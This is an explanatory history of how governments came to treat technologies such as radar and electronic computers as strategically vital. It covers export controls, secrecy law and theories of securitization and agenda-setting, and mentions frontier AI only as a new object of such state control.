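# How governments came to treat new technologies as strategically vital, from radar to frontier AI

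## What it means for a government to treat a technology as vital

A strategically vital technology is one whose development or spread a government treats as a matter of national security, not only of commerce or science. Over the past century, governments have treated radar, electronic computers, space launch, cryptography and semiconductors this way. By December 2026, the United States had applied several of the measures used for these technologies to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most of these technologies are dual-use, meaning that both militaries and civilian customers want them. A government that restricts one to protect its military lead therefore also restricts a business, but if it doesn't, rivals may be able to buy what its own forces rely on.

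No single act gives a technology this status, and it is more useful to ask what a government does than what it calls critical. Officials publish lists of critical technologies but may do little to support what they list. Between 1989 and 1992 the US Department of Defense issued annual plans that named twenty technologies as critical to American weapons, and in 1990 these included software production. Yet the office in charge of spreading a standard programming language across the Pentagon had a budget that peaked at $7 million, as Ding and Dafoe (2021) recount in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, and software research was among the first things cut in the defence reductions of the late 1980s. A government may also tightly control something that no official has ever called a priority.

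### Six forms of state treatment

The measures fall into six groups. The first four examples below come from Leung (2019), *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on the politics of new technologies in the United States.

| What the government does | Example |
|---|---|
| Names the technology a priority | In February 2019 President Donald Trump signed an order that made the development of AI a national priority. |
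| Funds it for security | After its founding in 1958, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) became a major funder of AI research at American universities. |
| Imposes secrecy | The National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-making and code-breaking service, used patent law to keep cryptographic inventions from publication. |
| Controls foreign access | Congress tightened the rules on satellite exports as China came to look like a rival in space. |
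| Controls domestic release or production | Since 2002 American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens have had to register with the government. |
| Owns or runs it | The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a federal commission the owner of the country's fissionable material. |

Governments do not adopt these measures in a fixed order. In AI, security funding came about six decades before the presidential order. In cryptography, secrecy came first, because government agencies did the work themselves long before there was an industry to fund or restrain. A government can also loosen or remove one control, which this report calls a reversal, while keeping the others. For example, it may lift export restrictions and continue to fund research.

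### The legal tools in the United States

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before passing goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. The United States runs two main systems, and which one covers an item can determine whether its maker has any foreign market. The State Department keeps the munitions list, under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, for items that the government regards as weapons. Companies that make a listed item must register with the department even if they never sell abroad, and most exports need a licence whatever the destination. The Commerce Department keeps a separate list for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Whether these need a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the purpose, so the same machine may need no licence for Canada but require one for China.

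Many entries on the dual-use list contain a capability threshold, a measured level of performance, such as a computer's speed, above which the control applies. As products improve, officials have to raise the threshold or the control will spread to ordinary goods. The list can also grow. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress told the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. That November, the Commerce Department asked for comment on a set of candidates. Those for AI alone ranged from neural networks to specialised chips.

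If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to an engineer who is a foreign national, US law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country. The company may need a licence for this "deemed export". Permanent residents are exempt, and the dual-use rules do not cover published information or basic research that scientists intend to publish. Export law can therefore do less to control a field whose research is open.

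A government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a private firm's research does not become classified merely because it is sensitive. Nuclear weapons design is the main exception. Agencies can also restrict private inventions under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. If a defence agency concludes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order, which forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. An order lasts a year at most, but the office can renew it repeatedly, and it can bind inventors who never took public money. The Act does not apply to inventors who do not seek a patent. For academic papers, the NSA had to rely largely on consent, and Leung describes a scheme under which cryptographers voluntarily submitted their work for review before publication.

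Governments also steer technologies as customers. In a procurement contract, the buyer sets the specifications and can require security clearances for the staff. This gives the state strong control where it is the main buyer, as in the American space industry. Priority powers go further because they let a government compel production, whereas export licensing only restricts sales. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, let a president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. The act also authorised loans and purchase commitments to build up production.

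### Which technologies deserve the attention

The law sets out what a government may do, but not when it will act. Ding and Dafoe take up a neighbouring question: which technologies *should* a government regard as strategic? Their answer rests on externalities, meaning gains or harms that fall on someone other than the party making the decision. A firm or a branch of the armed forces will look after an asset well enough if it bears the consequences itself. Where it does not, the top of the government has a reason to step in. They write the condition as a product:

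strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. Externality is the part of the benefit or risk that firms and individual military organisations will not attend to on their own. Nationalization here means the degree to which the externality favours one nation over its rivals, not state ownership. The three terms are multiplied, so if any of them is near zero, the product is too. Machine guns are essential to infantry, but most countries can easily make or buy them. ITER, a fusion experiment run by 35 nations, would be extremely hard for a competitor to match, but its results will spread to many countries. Aircraft engines score high on every term.

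Ding and Dafoe then distinguish three ways in which such externalities arise.

- The cumulative logic applies where early movers, large producers or experienced ones build up a lead that newcomers struggle to close. Private investors put in too little because the costs are high and the returns distant. Aircraft engines since 1945 are the standard example: China's defence firms still trailed the leading makers despite state support.
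- The infrastructure logic applies where a technology raises performance across a whole economy or military, and its developers cannot capture most of the gain. American railroads from 1850 to 1890 did this for labour, manufacturing and the food trade.
- The dependency logic applies where an essential good has few substitutes and so few suppliers that an adversary could cut it off. In the First World War the British blockade stopped Germany from importing nitrates, which it needed for explosives, from Chile, the source of almost 80 percent of the world's supply.

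Oil and computer chips have shown all three. Timing matters because an asset can become more or less strategically important as suppliers multiply or know-how spreads. Steel, for example, lost much of its strategic importance once its production methods became standard.

Nuclear weapons may score low on the formula, even though states control them more tightly than almost anything else, because governments already bear the full costs and benefits of having them. The formula identifies where *more* high-level attention would be useful, which is different from how strictly a government controls a technology. A loosely controlled technology can therefore score high.

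Officials do not reliably follow the logic either. Ding and Dafoe examine American policy during the technological rivalry with Japan in the 1980s and find that officials sometimes defined strategic goods too broadly and sometimes overlooked vital ones. In 1986 Washington declared the entire machine tool industry strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. Many of these tools were standard models available from several suppliers, and the limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were reducing the dependence on Japan. The Pentagon had also overlooked rayon. When the manufacturer Avtex announced in November 1988 that it was closing, it turned out to be the only producer of a fibre that American missiles and rockets needed. Certifying a replacement would have taken longer than the remaining supply would last, so officials had to negotiate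 a deal to keep the company open.

The framework yields a forecast only if one assumes that officials eventually recognise the externalities. Governments would then give security treatment to technologies with at least one strong logic and not to the rest. They would also match the measure to the logic, funding research where spillovers are large and securing sources of supply where a cut-off threatens. The machine tool and rayon cases suggest that the assumption is shaky. Ding and Dafoe's own causal claim is more modest. They expect states that identify strategic assets well to gain wealth and power, other things being equal, and they accept that too many other factors intervene to test this fully.

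### How officials come to act

Securitization theory does not depend on officials assessing the technology correctly. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in a 1998 book, and their approach is known as the Copenhagen School. They argue that an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something valued, and the relevant audience accepts this. Wertman and Kaunert (2023) list the components: a referent object, which is the thing under threat; a securitizing actor, who declares the threat; and an audience, which the actor must persuade. In a technology case these might be the nation, a defence minister and a cabinet committee. Once the audience accepts the claim, the government can justify measures that would be unacceptable in normal politics.

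Critics have worried most about the audience. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, point out that the original theory has only vague criteria for acceptance and that there are often several audiences. They cite Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003, for which Prime Minister Tony Blair had the formal agreement of Parliament but not the moral support of the public. They suggest looking for the "enabling audience", the one whose assent empowers the government to act. This refinement is badly needed for technology because much of the persuading happens in secret and the enabling audience may be a dozen people with security clearances.

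One proposal is to treat a change of policy as the sign that securitization has occurred. This is convenient but makes the explanation circular, because acceptance cannot explain a new control if the control is itself the evidence of acceptance. The Copenhagen School also counted a securitization as successful only if it led to emergency action outside the usual rules, and Floyd names several scholars who have asked whether that should be decisive. This matters here because many technology controls are routine. An official adds an entry to a list, and a licensing office applies it.

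Wæver was wary of forecasts. *A Methodological Discussion on Evaluating the Success of Any Securitizing Move* (2024) quotes his remark that "Theories don't predict, people do". Still, the theory suggests what we should find in the records. Before a major control, someone should have claimed that the nation's survival was at stake, and an identifiable body should have accepted that claim. The measure that followed should go beyond ordinary regulation. It counts against the theory if a control came out of a routine technical review in which nobody made such a claim, or if the body plainly accepted the claim and the government then did nothing unusual. Under the theory, two technologies of similar military value could also fare quite differently because one of them had a persuasive advocate.

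John Kingdon, an American political scientist, was more concerned with timing. His 1984 book on how issues reach the US government's agenda drew mainly on health and transport policy, but the argument is general. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces it to the 1972 "garbage can" model, which describes organisations where people look for problems to fit their solutions as often as the reverse. Kingdon described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years and with no particular crisis in mind. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel and shifts in mood. A major change becomes likely when the streams meet during a short window of opportunity, usually with the help of a policy entrepreneur, someone who has put time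 and energy into a proposal and is waiting for a chance to use it.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that a proposal may have to exist before a problem gets policymakers' attention, because they often turn to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch. Many opportunities to change policy arise, but most pass without a major change.

Kingdon's scheme can be applied to the history of technology controls. A signal is information that makes officials think a technology matters for security, such as a demonstration, an intelligence report or a trade figure. A sponsor is the agency, committee or official that argues the case inside government, much as Kingdon's entrepreneur does. A trigger is the dated event after which the government takes a decision that had been stalled or absent. If Kingdon is right, drafts of the policy should predate the trigger, and an equally alarming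 event should produce little where no proposal or sponsor was ready. This is easier to check than audience acceptance, since drafts and memoranda are dated. Once a government has acted, a historian can nearly always find a policy window that was open at the time, so windows that closed unused are better evidence. Kingdon was also explaining how an issue gets onto the agenda, which can happen without a law being passed.

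The two approaches are compatible. As Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka discuss, Léonard and Kaunert suggested using Kingdon's streams to distinguish the different audiences and how each affects the policy. Claiming an existential threat would then be one way for a sponsor to open a policy window.

### How control changes as a technology matures

Leung follows the development over decades of a "strategic general purpose technology", one with large economic value, security relevance and uses across many fields. She models three actors whose goals stay fixed while their resources change. The state wants growth, military strength and protection from risks; firms want profit; researchers want to pursue research. In the first phase, emergence and promise, the state pays for uncertain research in universities and government laboratories. In the second, commercialisation and proliferation, private funding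 takes over and the ability to innovate moves to firms. In the third, consolidation and contestation, a few large firms dominate, and the state, which now depends on their products, uses legislation to stop the technology from spreading to adversaries. A sudden event, such as a conspicuous failure or misuse, typically marks the start of this last phase.

Leung compared the model with three American histories: aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. Some of her results, simplified:

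| Expected as the technology matures | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| State's role in research funding shrinks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State depends more on commercial products | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State does more to stop firms spreading the technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State makes more use of legislation | No change | Yes | Yes |
| State clashes more with researchers over publication and talent | Not seen | Yes | Yes |
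| Public turns on firms that sell to the state | Not seen | Not seen | Yes |

Leung's predictions about funding and export restrictions held in every case, but her predictions about public opinion did poorly. She attributes the misses to whether a technology began with defence or civilian aims, whether the state was an indispensable customer, and how exposed particular firms were to the public.

The good fit is weaker evidence for the model than it appears. Leung revised the model in light of these same histories, so they are not an independent test of it. Her scoring is also sometimes generous. The table shows growing conflict between the state and cryptographers, although in her narrative the NSA had turned to commercial products by the 1980s and left researchers largely unmonitored. Her choice of cases also depended on judgments that others would dispute. She left out microprocessors because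 she rated their security relevance as low. Two years later Ding and Dafoe, from the same Oxford research circle, listed integrated circuits as strategic for both economic and military reasons from 1980 onward.

Leung's 2019 forecasts for AI are a fairer test. She expected the US government to use export controls, with limited effect on software. She also expected firms to split over whether to work with the military, and AI researchers, who had just pushed Google out of a Pentagon drone-imaging project, to lose influence. She acknowledged that unusual tension with China might lead the US government to direct domestic industry far more firmly than the model implied.

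Leung's distinction between defence-first and civilian-first technologies matters for comparisons with AI because "civilian technology turned strategic" describes some of the five older cases better than others. It hardly fits space launch, since the early rockets came out of missile programmes. The US Army paid for ENIAC, a pioneering electronic computer of the 1940s. Radar had a civilian forerunner in a ship detector of 1904, but armed services sponsored most of the work in the 1930s. Leung classes cryptography as defence-first because the NSA developed it in secret, even though university researchers independently founded the modern public field in the 1970s. Semiconductors fit best, because the transistor came from a telephone company's laboratory, although military orders later supported much of the early chip industry. Leung classes AI as civilian-first, despite ARPA's early funding.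 Where a technology was developed inside the armed forces, there may be no takeover by security agencies to date, and the more useful decisions to date are those that let private firms in and limited what they could sell.

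## Radar, 1904 to 1940

Ships and aircraft reflect radio waves, and engineers in several countries noticed this long before any government treated it as important. A German inventor patented a ship detector in 1904 but could not interest industry or the navy. US Navy researchers observed the effect in 1922 and again in 1930, but their project stayed small for years. Britain began later, but by the spring of 1939 it had twenty radar stations covering its east coast. The physics was the same everywhere, so most of the difference must come from what officials needed and who controlled the money.

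### The echo principle

A radar transmitter sends out a short burst of radio waves. An aircraft in the beam scatters a little of the energy back, and a receiver near the transmitter picks up the echo. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, c, so if the echo returns after time t, the aircraft is at distance R = ct/2. At 15 kilometres the delay is a ten-thousandth of a second. Two American naval officers coined the word "radar", short for radio detection and ranging, in 1940.

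The difficulty is that the echo is extremely weak. The outgoing energy spreads over an area that grows with R², so an aircraft at twice the distance intercepts a quarter as much of it. The echo spreads in the same way on its return, which costs another factor of four. Hence:

received power ∝ transmitted power / R⁴

Doubling a radar's range with the same aerials and receiver takes 16 times the transmitter power (2⁴), and a tenfold increase in power extends the range by less than 80 percent. Robert Page, who built the US Navy's first pulse radar set, spent most of his time on the project in 1934 getting enough power out of his transmitter, according to *New Eye for the Navy* (Allison, 1981), a history of radar at the US Naval Research Laboratory.

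A cruder method leaves the transmitter on continuously. The receiver then gets both the direct wave and a reflection from the aircraft. As the aircraft moves, the two waves alternately reinforce and cancel each other, and the signal flutters. The flutter shows that something is nearby but not how far away it is. The American discoveries of 1922 and 1930 and the British test of 1935 all relied on this effect.

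### Early discoveries in Germany and the United States

In 1903 and 1904 the German engineer Christian Hülsmeyer used a spark transmitter to detect echoes from barges on the Rhine. He patented the device in Germany and Britain as a way to find ships in fog or at night. It could not directly measure distance, and Allison judges that it was too crude to interest private companies or the German Navy. Radio engineers were also moving to long waves, which suited communication better but produced only slight echoes. Hülsmeyer's work had no influence on later radar.

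In September 1922 Albert Hoyt Taylor and Leo Young, who worked at a US Navy radio laboratory in Washington, placed a receiver across the Potomac from their transmitter. The signal faded in and out as a wooden steamer, the *Dorchester*, passed between them. Taylor wrote to the Navy's Bureau of Engineering that destroyers some miles apart might use the effect to detect an enemy ship passing between them in fog or darkness. Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, calls this the discovery of radar, but the Navy did not authorise Taylor to continue. Stanford Hooper, then head of the bureau's radio division, later explained that no suitable tube existed to generate such short waves, and that other work was more urgent. He may have been right, since, as Allison points out, a clumsy early set could have put the Navy off the idea.

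The second discovery came on 24 June 1930, at the Naval Research Laboratory (NRL). Young and Lawrence Hyland were testing radio beams for guiding aircraft when the needle of Hyland's meter began to swing as planes flew past. Taylor sent the bureau an eleven-page report that November, and the laboratory's acting director followed it with a letter in January 1931. According to Boslaugh's *Birth of Radio Location in the United States Navy*, the bureau replied within three days. It approved a project to detect enemy ships and aircraft by radio and ordered the laboratory to keep it confidential, but provided no additional staff.

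The work was therefore kept secret before it was seriously funded, and the secrecy soon protected little. In March 1933 three engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories described the same effect in a professional journal, including the flutter from an aircraft overhead. Taylor's group responded by applying for a patent, which made the principle public when the Patent Office issued it in November 1934. Meanwhile the Navy had furloughed the engineer in charge, leaving one man to split his time between radio detection and another project.

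The Depression and the naval treaties explain part of this neglect. Edgar Oberlin, the laboratory's director, blamed the way the Navy paid for research. He complained in 1931 that each bureau funded what met its own immediate needs, and that a fleet commander would see the value of radio detection more readily than a bureau with an overcommitted budget. In Ding and Dafoe's terms this was an externality, because the bureau would bear the cost while most of the benefit went elsewhere. Oberlin was not a neutral witness, because he was also fighting the bureau's takeover of his laboratory. He lost his post in March 1932.

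Congress was more generous. In February 1934 the laboratory showed its equipment to the House subcommittee on naval appropriations. According to *The Road To Radar* in Invention & Technology, the system could warn of aircraft dozens of miles away, but its transmitting and receiving aerials had to stand too far apart to fit on a ship. Page then began work on pulses, which might solve this problem. In early 1935, after a personal appeal from Taylor and a colleague, the subcommittee added $100,000 to the laboratory's budget, raising the direct appropriation by 51 percent.

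Rudolf Kühnhold, the scientific director of the German Navy's signals laboratory in Kiel, was trying to locate ships by underwater sound when he became convinced that only radio would be accurate enough. This led to Seetakt, a shipborne set of 1936 that could detect other ships at 6 to 10 nautical miles and was the first naval radar to enter service. In France, the liner *Normandie* carried a radio detector for icebergs and ships in 1935, much as Hülsmeyer had proposed, and the press reported on it freely.

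### Britain looks for a defence against the bomber

British officials started with an urgent military problem and no technology to solve it. Between the wars, Royal Air Force (RAF) doctrine held that an air force should win by bombing the enemy nation until its people lost the will to fight. According to a history published by the RAF, British airmen and much of the public expected an enemy to do the same to Britain. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a senior minister, told the House of Commons that the bomber would always get through. In the air exercises of summer 1934, many bombers reached their targets without meeting a fighter.

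That June, A. P. Rowe, a civilian on the Air Ministry's scientific staff, gathered all the files he could find on air defence, 53 in total. He found that the Air Staff had thought carefully about fighters, balloons and ways of operating without early warning, but had made little or no attempt to call on science. In a memorandum, he proposed that the ministry's director of scientific research warn the Secretary of State for Air that unless scientists found a new method of defence, Britain would probably lose the next war if it began within ten years. Rowe admitted that he had no method to suggest, so in Kingdon's terms he was sponsoring a problem that did not yet have a policy.

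The director, H. E. Wimperis, agreed with him and in November 1934 set up a committee for the scientific study of air defence under Henry Tizard, an experienced government scientific adviser. Its outside members included the physicist P. M. S. Blackett and the Nobel laureate A. V. Hill. Tizard had no power to give orders or spend money, but he led the group so firmly that people called it the Tizard Committee.

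Wimperis also asked Robert Watson-Watt, head of the radio department at the National Physical Laboratory, whether a "death ray" was possible, meaning a radio beam that could destroy an aircraft or injure its pilot. Watson-Watt's assistant, Arnold Wilkins, did the calculation. According to Purbeck Radar, he reported that such damage was impossible at a distance but that the energy an aircraft reflected should be detectable at useful ranges.

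Some illustrative figures, not Wilkins's own, show why both conclusions can hold. A one-megawatt transmitter with an aerial that concentrated its power a thousandfold would deliver about 3 watts per square metre at 5 kilometres, while a resting pilot's body produces roughly 100 watts of heat. A radio receiver, however, can detect far less than a billionth of a watt.

The committee heard this result at its first meeting, on 28 January 1935, and asked for numbers on detection. Watson-Watt drafted a second memorandum on 12 February, according to *1935*, a short history from the UK Solar System Data Centre. Nobody on his team had yet done an experiment, but he drew on Wilkins's calculations to argue that the heat, sound and light from an aircraft were too unreliable to use, and that the defenders would have to illuminate it with their own radio waves. He proposed short pulses, which researchers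 already used to measure the height of the ionosphere, the electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. He also suggested a way to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones.

Later in 1935 an American congressman, James Scrugham, asked the admiral who headed the Navy's Bureau of Engineering about energy rays that might stop aircraft or ships. The admiral was doubtful, and the matter went no further. In London a radio scientist had been asked the question, and a committee was waiting for anything that might help.

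### The Daventry test

Wimperis now needed money from Hugh Dowding, the air marshal responsible for research at the Air Ministry. Dowding was interested but wanted a simple demonstration first. Purbeck Radar and Bournemouth University's *The Daventry Demonstration* both give the requested sum as £10,000. Allison, who draws on the participants' memoirs, gives no figure for this first grant, so the sum is less certain than the dates.

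The experimenters used the BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry, which sent out 10 kilowatts continuously at a wavelength of 49 metres, in a beam about 30 degrees wide. On the evening of 25 February 1935, Wilkins and a driver put up two aerials in a farmer's field near Weedon. Their laboratory was a converted Morris ambulance (IET Archives, *28 February 2015 80th anniversary of the birth of British radar*, 2015). The receiver came from the National Physical Laboratory's ionosphere research, according to the Science Museum Group's *Radar apparatus for the detection of radio echoes from aircraft*.

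The next morning a Heyford bomber flew back and forth through the beam. On the first pass it was too far east and the screen showed nothing. On later passes the trace moved, and the observers estimated they could detect the aircraft at about eight miles (13 kilometres). The four men at the site were Watson-Watt, Wilkins, Rowe and the driver, according to Radar Pages' *Chain Home Radar*, which uses an account that goes back to Wilkins. Rowe later dismissed stories that senior officers had congratulated the inventors. He had been the only representative of the service departments, and he knew that the equipment had detected an aircraft but had not located it.

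This satisfied the Tizard Committee and Dowding. By 13 May four scientists had moved to Orford Ness, a remote site on the Suffolk coast, according to Bournemouth University's *After the Daventry Demonstration*. They tracked an aircraft to 29 miles in June and to 56 miles in September. Under the fourth-power law, nearly doubling the range required a roughly fourteenfold improvement in the combined performance of the transmitter, aerials and receiver.

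The project then gained political support when the Committee of Imperial Defence, through which ministers and service chiefs had planned since 1902, took the Tizard Committee under its authority and helped it secure more money. In March 1936 an experimental station began operating at Bawdsey Manor, a country estate the government had bought for the project. The RAF took it over in May 1937, and four more stations were ready within a year. These stations and those that followed became known as Chain Home.

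### Why the same evidence had different effects

As an experiment, Daventry was no more advanced than earlier American work. It repeated the continuous-wave effect that NRL had found in 1930. In December 1934, two months before Daventry, Page had obtained pulse echoes from a small plane flying along the Potomac, although his receiver blurred them with the outgoing pulse. The table compares the two programmes.

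| | US Navy | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Observation that started the project | June 1930 | February 1935 |
| Pulse echoes from an aircraft | December 1934 | By June 1935 |
| First production equipment in service | 1940, on warships | May 1937, at Bawdsey |
| Development staff in autumn 1940 | 18 at NRL | About 500 |

After his December test Page worked alone for almost a year. His half-built receiver sat untouched in the laboratory's workshop for two months, and at one point he charged its design to a communications project because the radar money had nearly run out. After Page and a colleague had tracked a plane to 17 miles, a demonstration to two of the bureau's officers on 10 June 1936 proved decisive for the US Navy. Two days later the bureau gave the project the highest priority and made it secret, with orders to keep the number of people who knew about it to an "irreducible minimum".

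Those orders also cut off the US Army. Its radar researchers had been reading NRL's monthly reports, which suddenly stopped mentioning radio detection. One of them, William Hershberger, correctly guessed from the omission that the Navy had succeeded. Allison found little sign of further communication between the two services on radar until about 1940, though Page remembered a good deal of it.

Technical constraints may explain part of the American delay. The Navy needed a set that could fit on a ship, while the British could put up masts more than 100 metres high and ignore the weight. But the US Army had no such constraint. The Navy suggested in January 1932 that stations on land could guard an area against aircraft. William Blair, who ran the Army's signals laboratories, had already seen the Navy's equipment and thought infrared detection was a better investment. The Army added radio to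 its own detection project that year but gave it little support until 1936.

Britain was also more willing than the United States to accept unfinished equipment. Watson-Watt believed in giving the RAF a third-best device at once, because the second-best would come too late. NRL admitted in October 1940 that the US Navy was reluctant to accept anything short of perfection. Geography probably explains much of this difference. British officials expected bombers from across the Channel and feared losing a war by a particular date, whereas the United States had an ocean on either side.

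### Did civilians or officers bring about the change?

Political scientists have used this episode to debate how armed forces change. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Posen tests two theories against interwar Britain, France and Germany. Organisation theory predicts that armed forces will keep to familiar methods and prefer the offensive. Balance-of-power theory predicts that governments will override these habits when a foreign threat grows. Posen finds balance-of-power theory more useful, and sees British air defence as a change that civilians forced on an air force committed to bombing.

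Stephen Peter Rosen disagrees in *Winning the Next War*, arguing that scholars often overstate civilian intervention. He says that RAF officers had been building an air-defence system since the First World War and that radar filled a gap in it. The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation* applies his approach to the British and German air forces and stresses that new equipment becomes a military capability only when strategy and resources support it.

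Rowe's 53 files partly support Rosen, since they show that the Air Staff had worked seriously on defence, but they also show that it had not solved the problem of early warning. Rowe, Wimperis, Tizard, Watson-Watt and Wilkins were also all civilians, though none was a politician overruling the military. Rowe and Wimperis worked inside the Air Ministry, and the money depended on Dowding, a serving officer. Posen's argument better explains the contrast with the United States, where researchers had earlier results but no nearby enemy, and waited years for support. The threat seems to explain how fast Britain spent money on radar. Rosen's officers help to explain why the RAF could use it so quickly, because an organisation for directing fighters already existed. In the 1950s, electronic computers began to take over part of that work.

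### The Tizard Mission

By 1939 Britain, Germany, France and the United States all had secret radar programmes. In November of that year Tizard began to argue that Britain should share its secrets with the Americans because it would need their factories. Opponents feared that the information would leak to Germany or that Britain would gain little in return for giving away so much. When Watson-Watt insisted that the Americans had nothing to teach Britain and that British production would overtake theirs within a year, Tizard replied that it had never done so before.

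The German advance through the Low Countries and France in May 1940 weakened opposition to the plan, and the British military chiefs endorsed it on 18 May. On 8 July the British ambassador, Lord Lothian, offered President Franklin Roosevelt full details of British equipment without demanding anything in return. Lothian said openly that Britain wanted to use the American radio industry. Roosevelt and his cabinet agreed three days later.

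Tizard reached Washington in late August, and his colleagues followed with drawings, films and a cavity magnetron, a new kind of tube for generating microwaves. John Randall and Harry Boot had first run one at the University of Birmingham in February. It produced about 400 watts at a wavelength of 9.8 centimetres, far more than any other available tube could at that wavelength. An aerial small enough for an aircraft can focus waves this short into a narrow beam, which avoids the ground reflections that limited earlier airborne sets.

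In July, Rear Admiral Harold Bowen, who ran the Naval Research Laboratory, had doubted that Britain could lead in radar because he considered it so backward in naval engineering. After a month of meetings with the British, his laboratory reported that the US Navy was behind in every category of operational radar and had gained more from the exchange than the British had. The Americans had held back a few secrets, including the Norden bombsight.

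Britain had relaxed its controls only to give an ally access, while still keeping the technology from Germany, because it was shorter of factories than of knowledge. On 4 October the US Chief of Naval Operations authorised NRL to increase its radar staff several-fold. Two days later engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories ran the magnetron for the first time in the United States, and soon began making copies.

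## Electronic computers, 1943 to 2006

The first electronic computers, like most early radar, were built for the military. British engineers built Colossus in 1943 to help break German teleprinter ciphers. ENIAC, the US Army's machine at the University of Pennsylvania, began running in late 1945, just after the war ended. Its first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing.

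For about fifteen years, the US government's role in electronic computing was mostly to pay for the machines. From the 1960s it also tried to keep the fastest computers out of other countries' weapons programmes. By the 1990s it was repeatedly raising the speed above which its restrictions applied, because ordinary computers kept exceeding it.

### Government money and the early industry

By 1950 the federal government was spending $15 million to $20 million a year on computing. It spent far more on aircraft and missiles, but the National Research Council estimates that government supplied roughly three-quarters of the computing field's funding before 1960. The council draws partly on the work of Kenneth Flamm, an economist who wrote a history of the industry, and on Army surveys that listed every stored-program computer in use in the country. Federal agencies and their contractors had a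 large share of these computers. Federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s and still about 35 percent in 1963.

Nobody planned this support as a whole. The Navy helped its wartime code-breaking engineers set up a private company in Minnesota so it would not lose their skills. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons laboratories, bought the fastest machines it could get. IBM built its 701 computer, also called the Defense Calculator, partly on the assurance that the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories would each take at least one.

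### Whirlwind

The most expensive of these projects began as a flight simulator. In 1944 the Navy was using simulators to train pilots and test new designs, but each type of aircraft needed its own computer. The Navy wanted a single simulator that could imitate any aircraft, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took on the work. Jay Forrester, who led the computer side, soon concluded that analogue machines, which represent quantities by continuously varying signals, would be too slow to respond to a pilot in real time. He had heard about the digital electronics in ENIAC, and in early 1946 he decided to build Whirlwind, a general-purpose digital computer that would simulate flight as only one of its uses.

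A real-time computer must finish each calculation before the event it is tracking changes, and the memory of the day was too slow for this. Other laboratories stored data as pulses of sound travelling through mercury, so a processor had to wait for the right pulse to come round. Forrester first tried electrostatic tubes, which were expensive and unreliable and held little data. He then used small magnetic cores, each storing one binary digit in the direction of its magnetisation. By 1953 cores had replaced all of Whirlwind's memory and could deliver an item in nine microseconds.

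The Navy had agreed to a two-year project costing $875,000. Forrester raised his estimate for the computer alone to $1.9 million in March 1946 and to almost $3 million by 1947. By 1949 Whirlwind was taking nearly 65 percent of the mathematics budget of the Office of Naval Research (ONR) and almost a tenth of its total spending on contract research. The flight trainer ONR had paid for had become a large computer with no defined military task. When the Pentagon moved to centralise computer research, ONR planned to cut Whirlwind's annual budget from $1.15 million to $250,000 in 1951.

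The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and American officials began to worry about Soviet bombers. Later that year George Valley, a physics professor at MIT, pressed the Air Force to improve its air defences, and the Air Force put him in charge of a committee to study the problem. Valley needed a machine that could combine reports from many radars fast enough to direct fighters, and Forrester was building one at MIT. Valley persuaded the Air Force to pay for it. In the end ONR spent about $3.6 million on Whirlwind and the Air Force $13.8 million.

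The idea of using digital computers this way predated the Soviet test. *Forecast for Military Systems Using Electronic Digital Computers* (1948), which MIT prepared in connection with Whirlwind, listed guided missiles, integrated radar networks and cryptography among the armed services' interests. It also considered the time, money and staff the work would need. ONR's support weakened anyway. In early 1950, the MIT Servomechanisms Laboratory (1950), where Forrester worked, still described Whirlwind as a computer for problems in mathematics, science, engineering and simulation. The sequence fits Kingdon's account well because specialists had a solution ready, the Soviet test gave the Air Force an urgent problem, and Valley connected the two.

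Valley thought anyone who believed that the resulting system had won acceptance "because of its excellence alone" was gullible, according to *The Air Force Goes Digital* (Rozee, 2015), a thesis on how MIT won over the commanders.

### The SAGE air-defence system

That system was the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. In 1951, after a study group recommended a dedicated laboratory, MIT set up what is now Lincoln Laboratory to develop it. Radars on land, on ships and in aircraft sent their readings to a direction centre, often over telephone lines. There a computer combined more than 100 sources of information and displayed the detected aircraft on screens, where operators could select one with a light pen. In Britain's wartime system, people had done this work with telephones and plotting tables. Each SAGE centre had two computers, one running and one on standby.

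The first SAGE centre opened in 1958, and by 1963 there were 23. The National Research Council puts the project's total cost at $8 billion to $12 billion. IBM built 56 computers for SAGE and earned more than $500 million, or about $9 million a machine. At the peak, 7,000 to 8,000 IBM employees worked on the project. Noble reports in *IBM Research Center* that Air Force contracts brought in over half of IBM's revenue from electronic data processing during the 1950s. Most of that Air Force revenue came from SAGE, and some came from work on the B-52 bomber.

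SAGE was out of date as a defence by the time it was complete. After the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957, the Pentagon feared missiles more than bombers, and SAGE could not stop missiles. The centres stayed open into the 1980s, but their work was less urgent.

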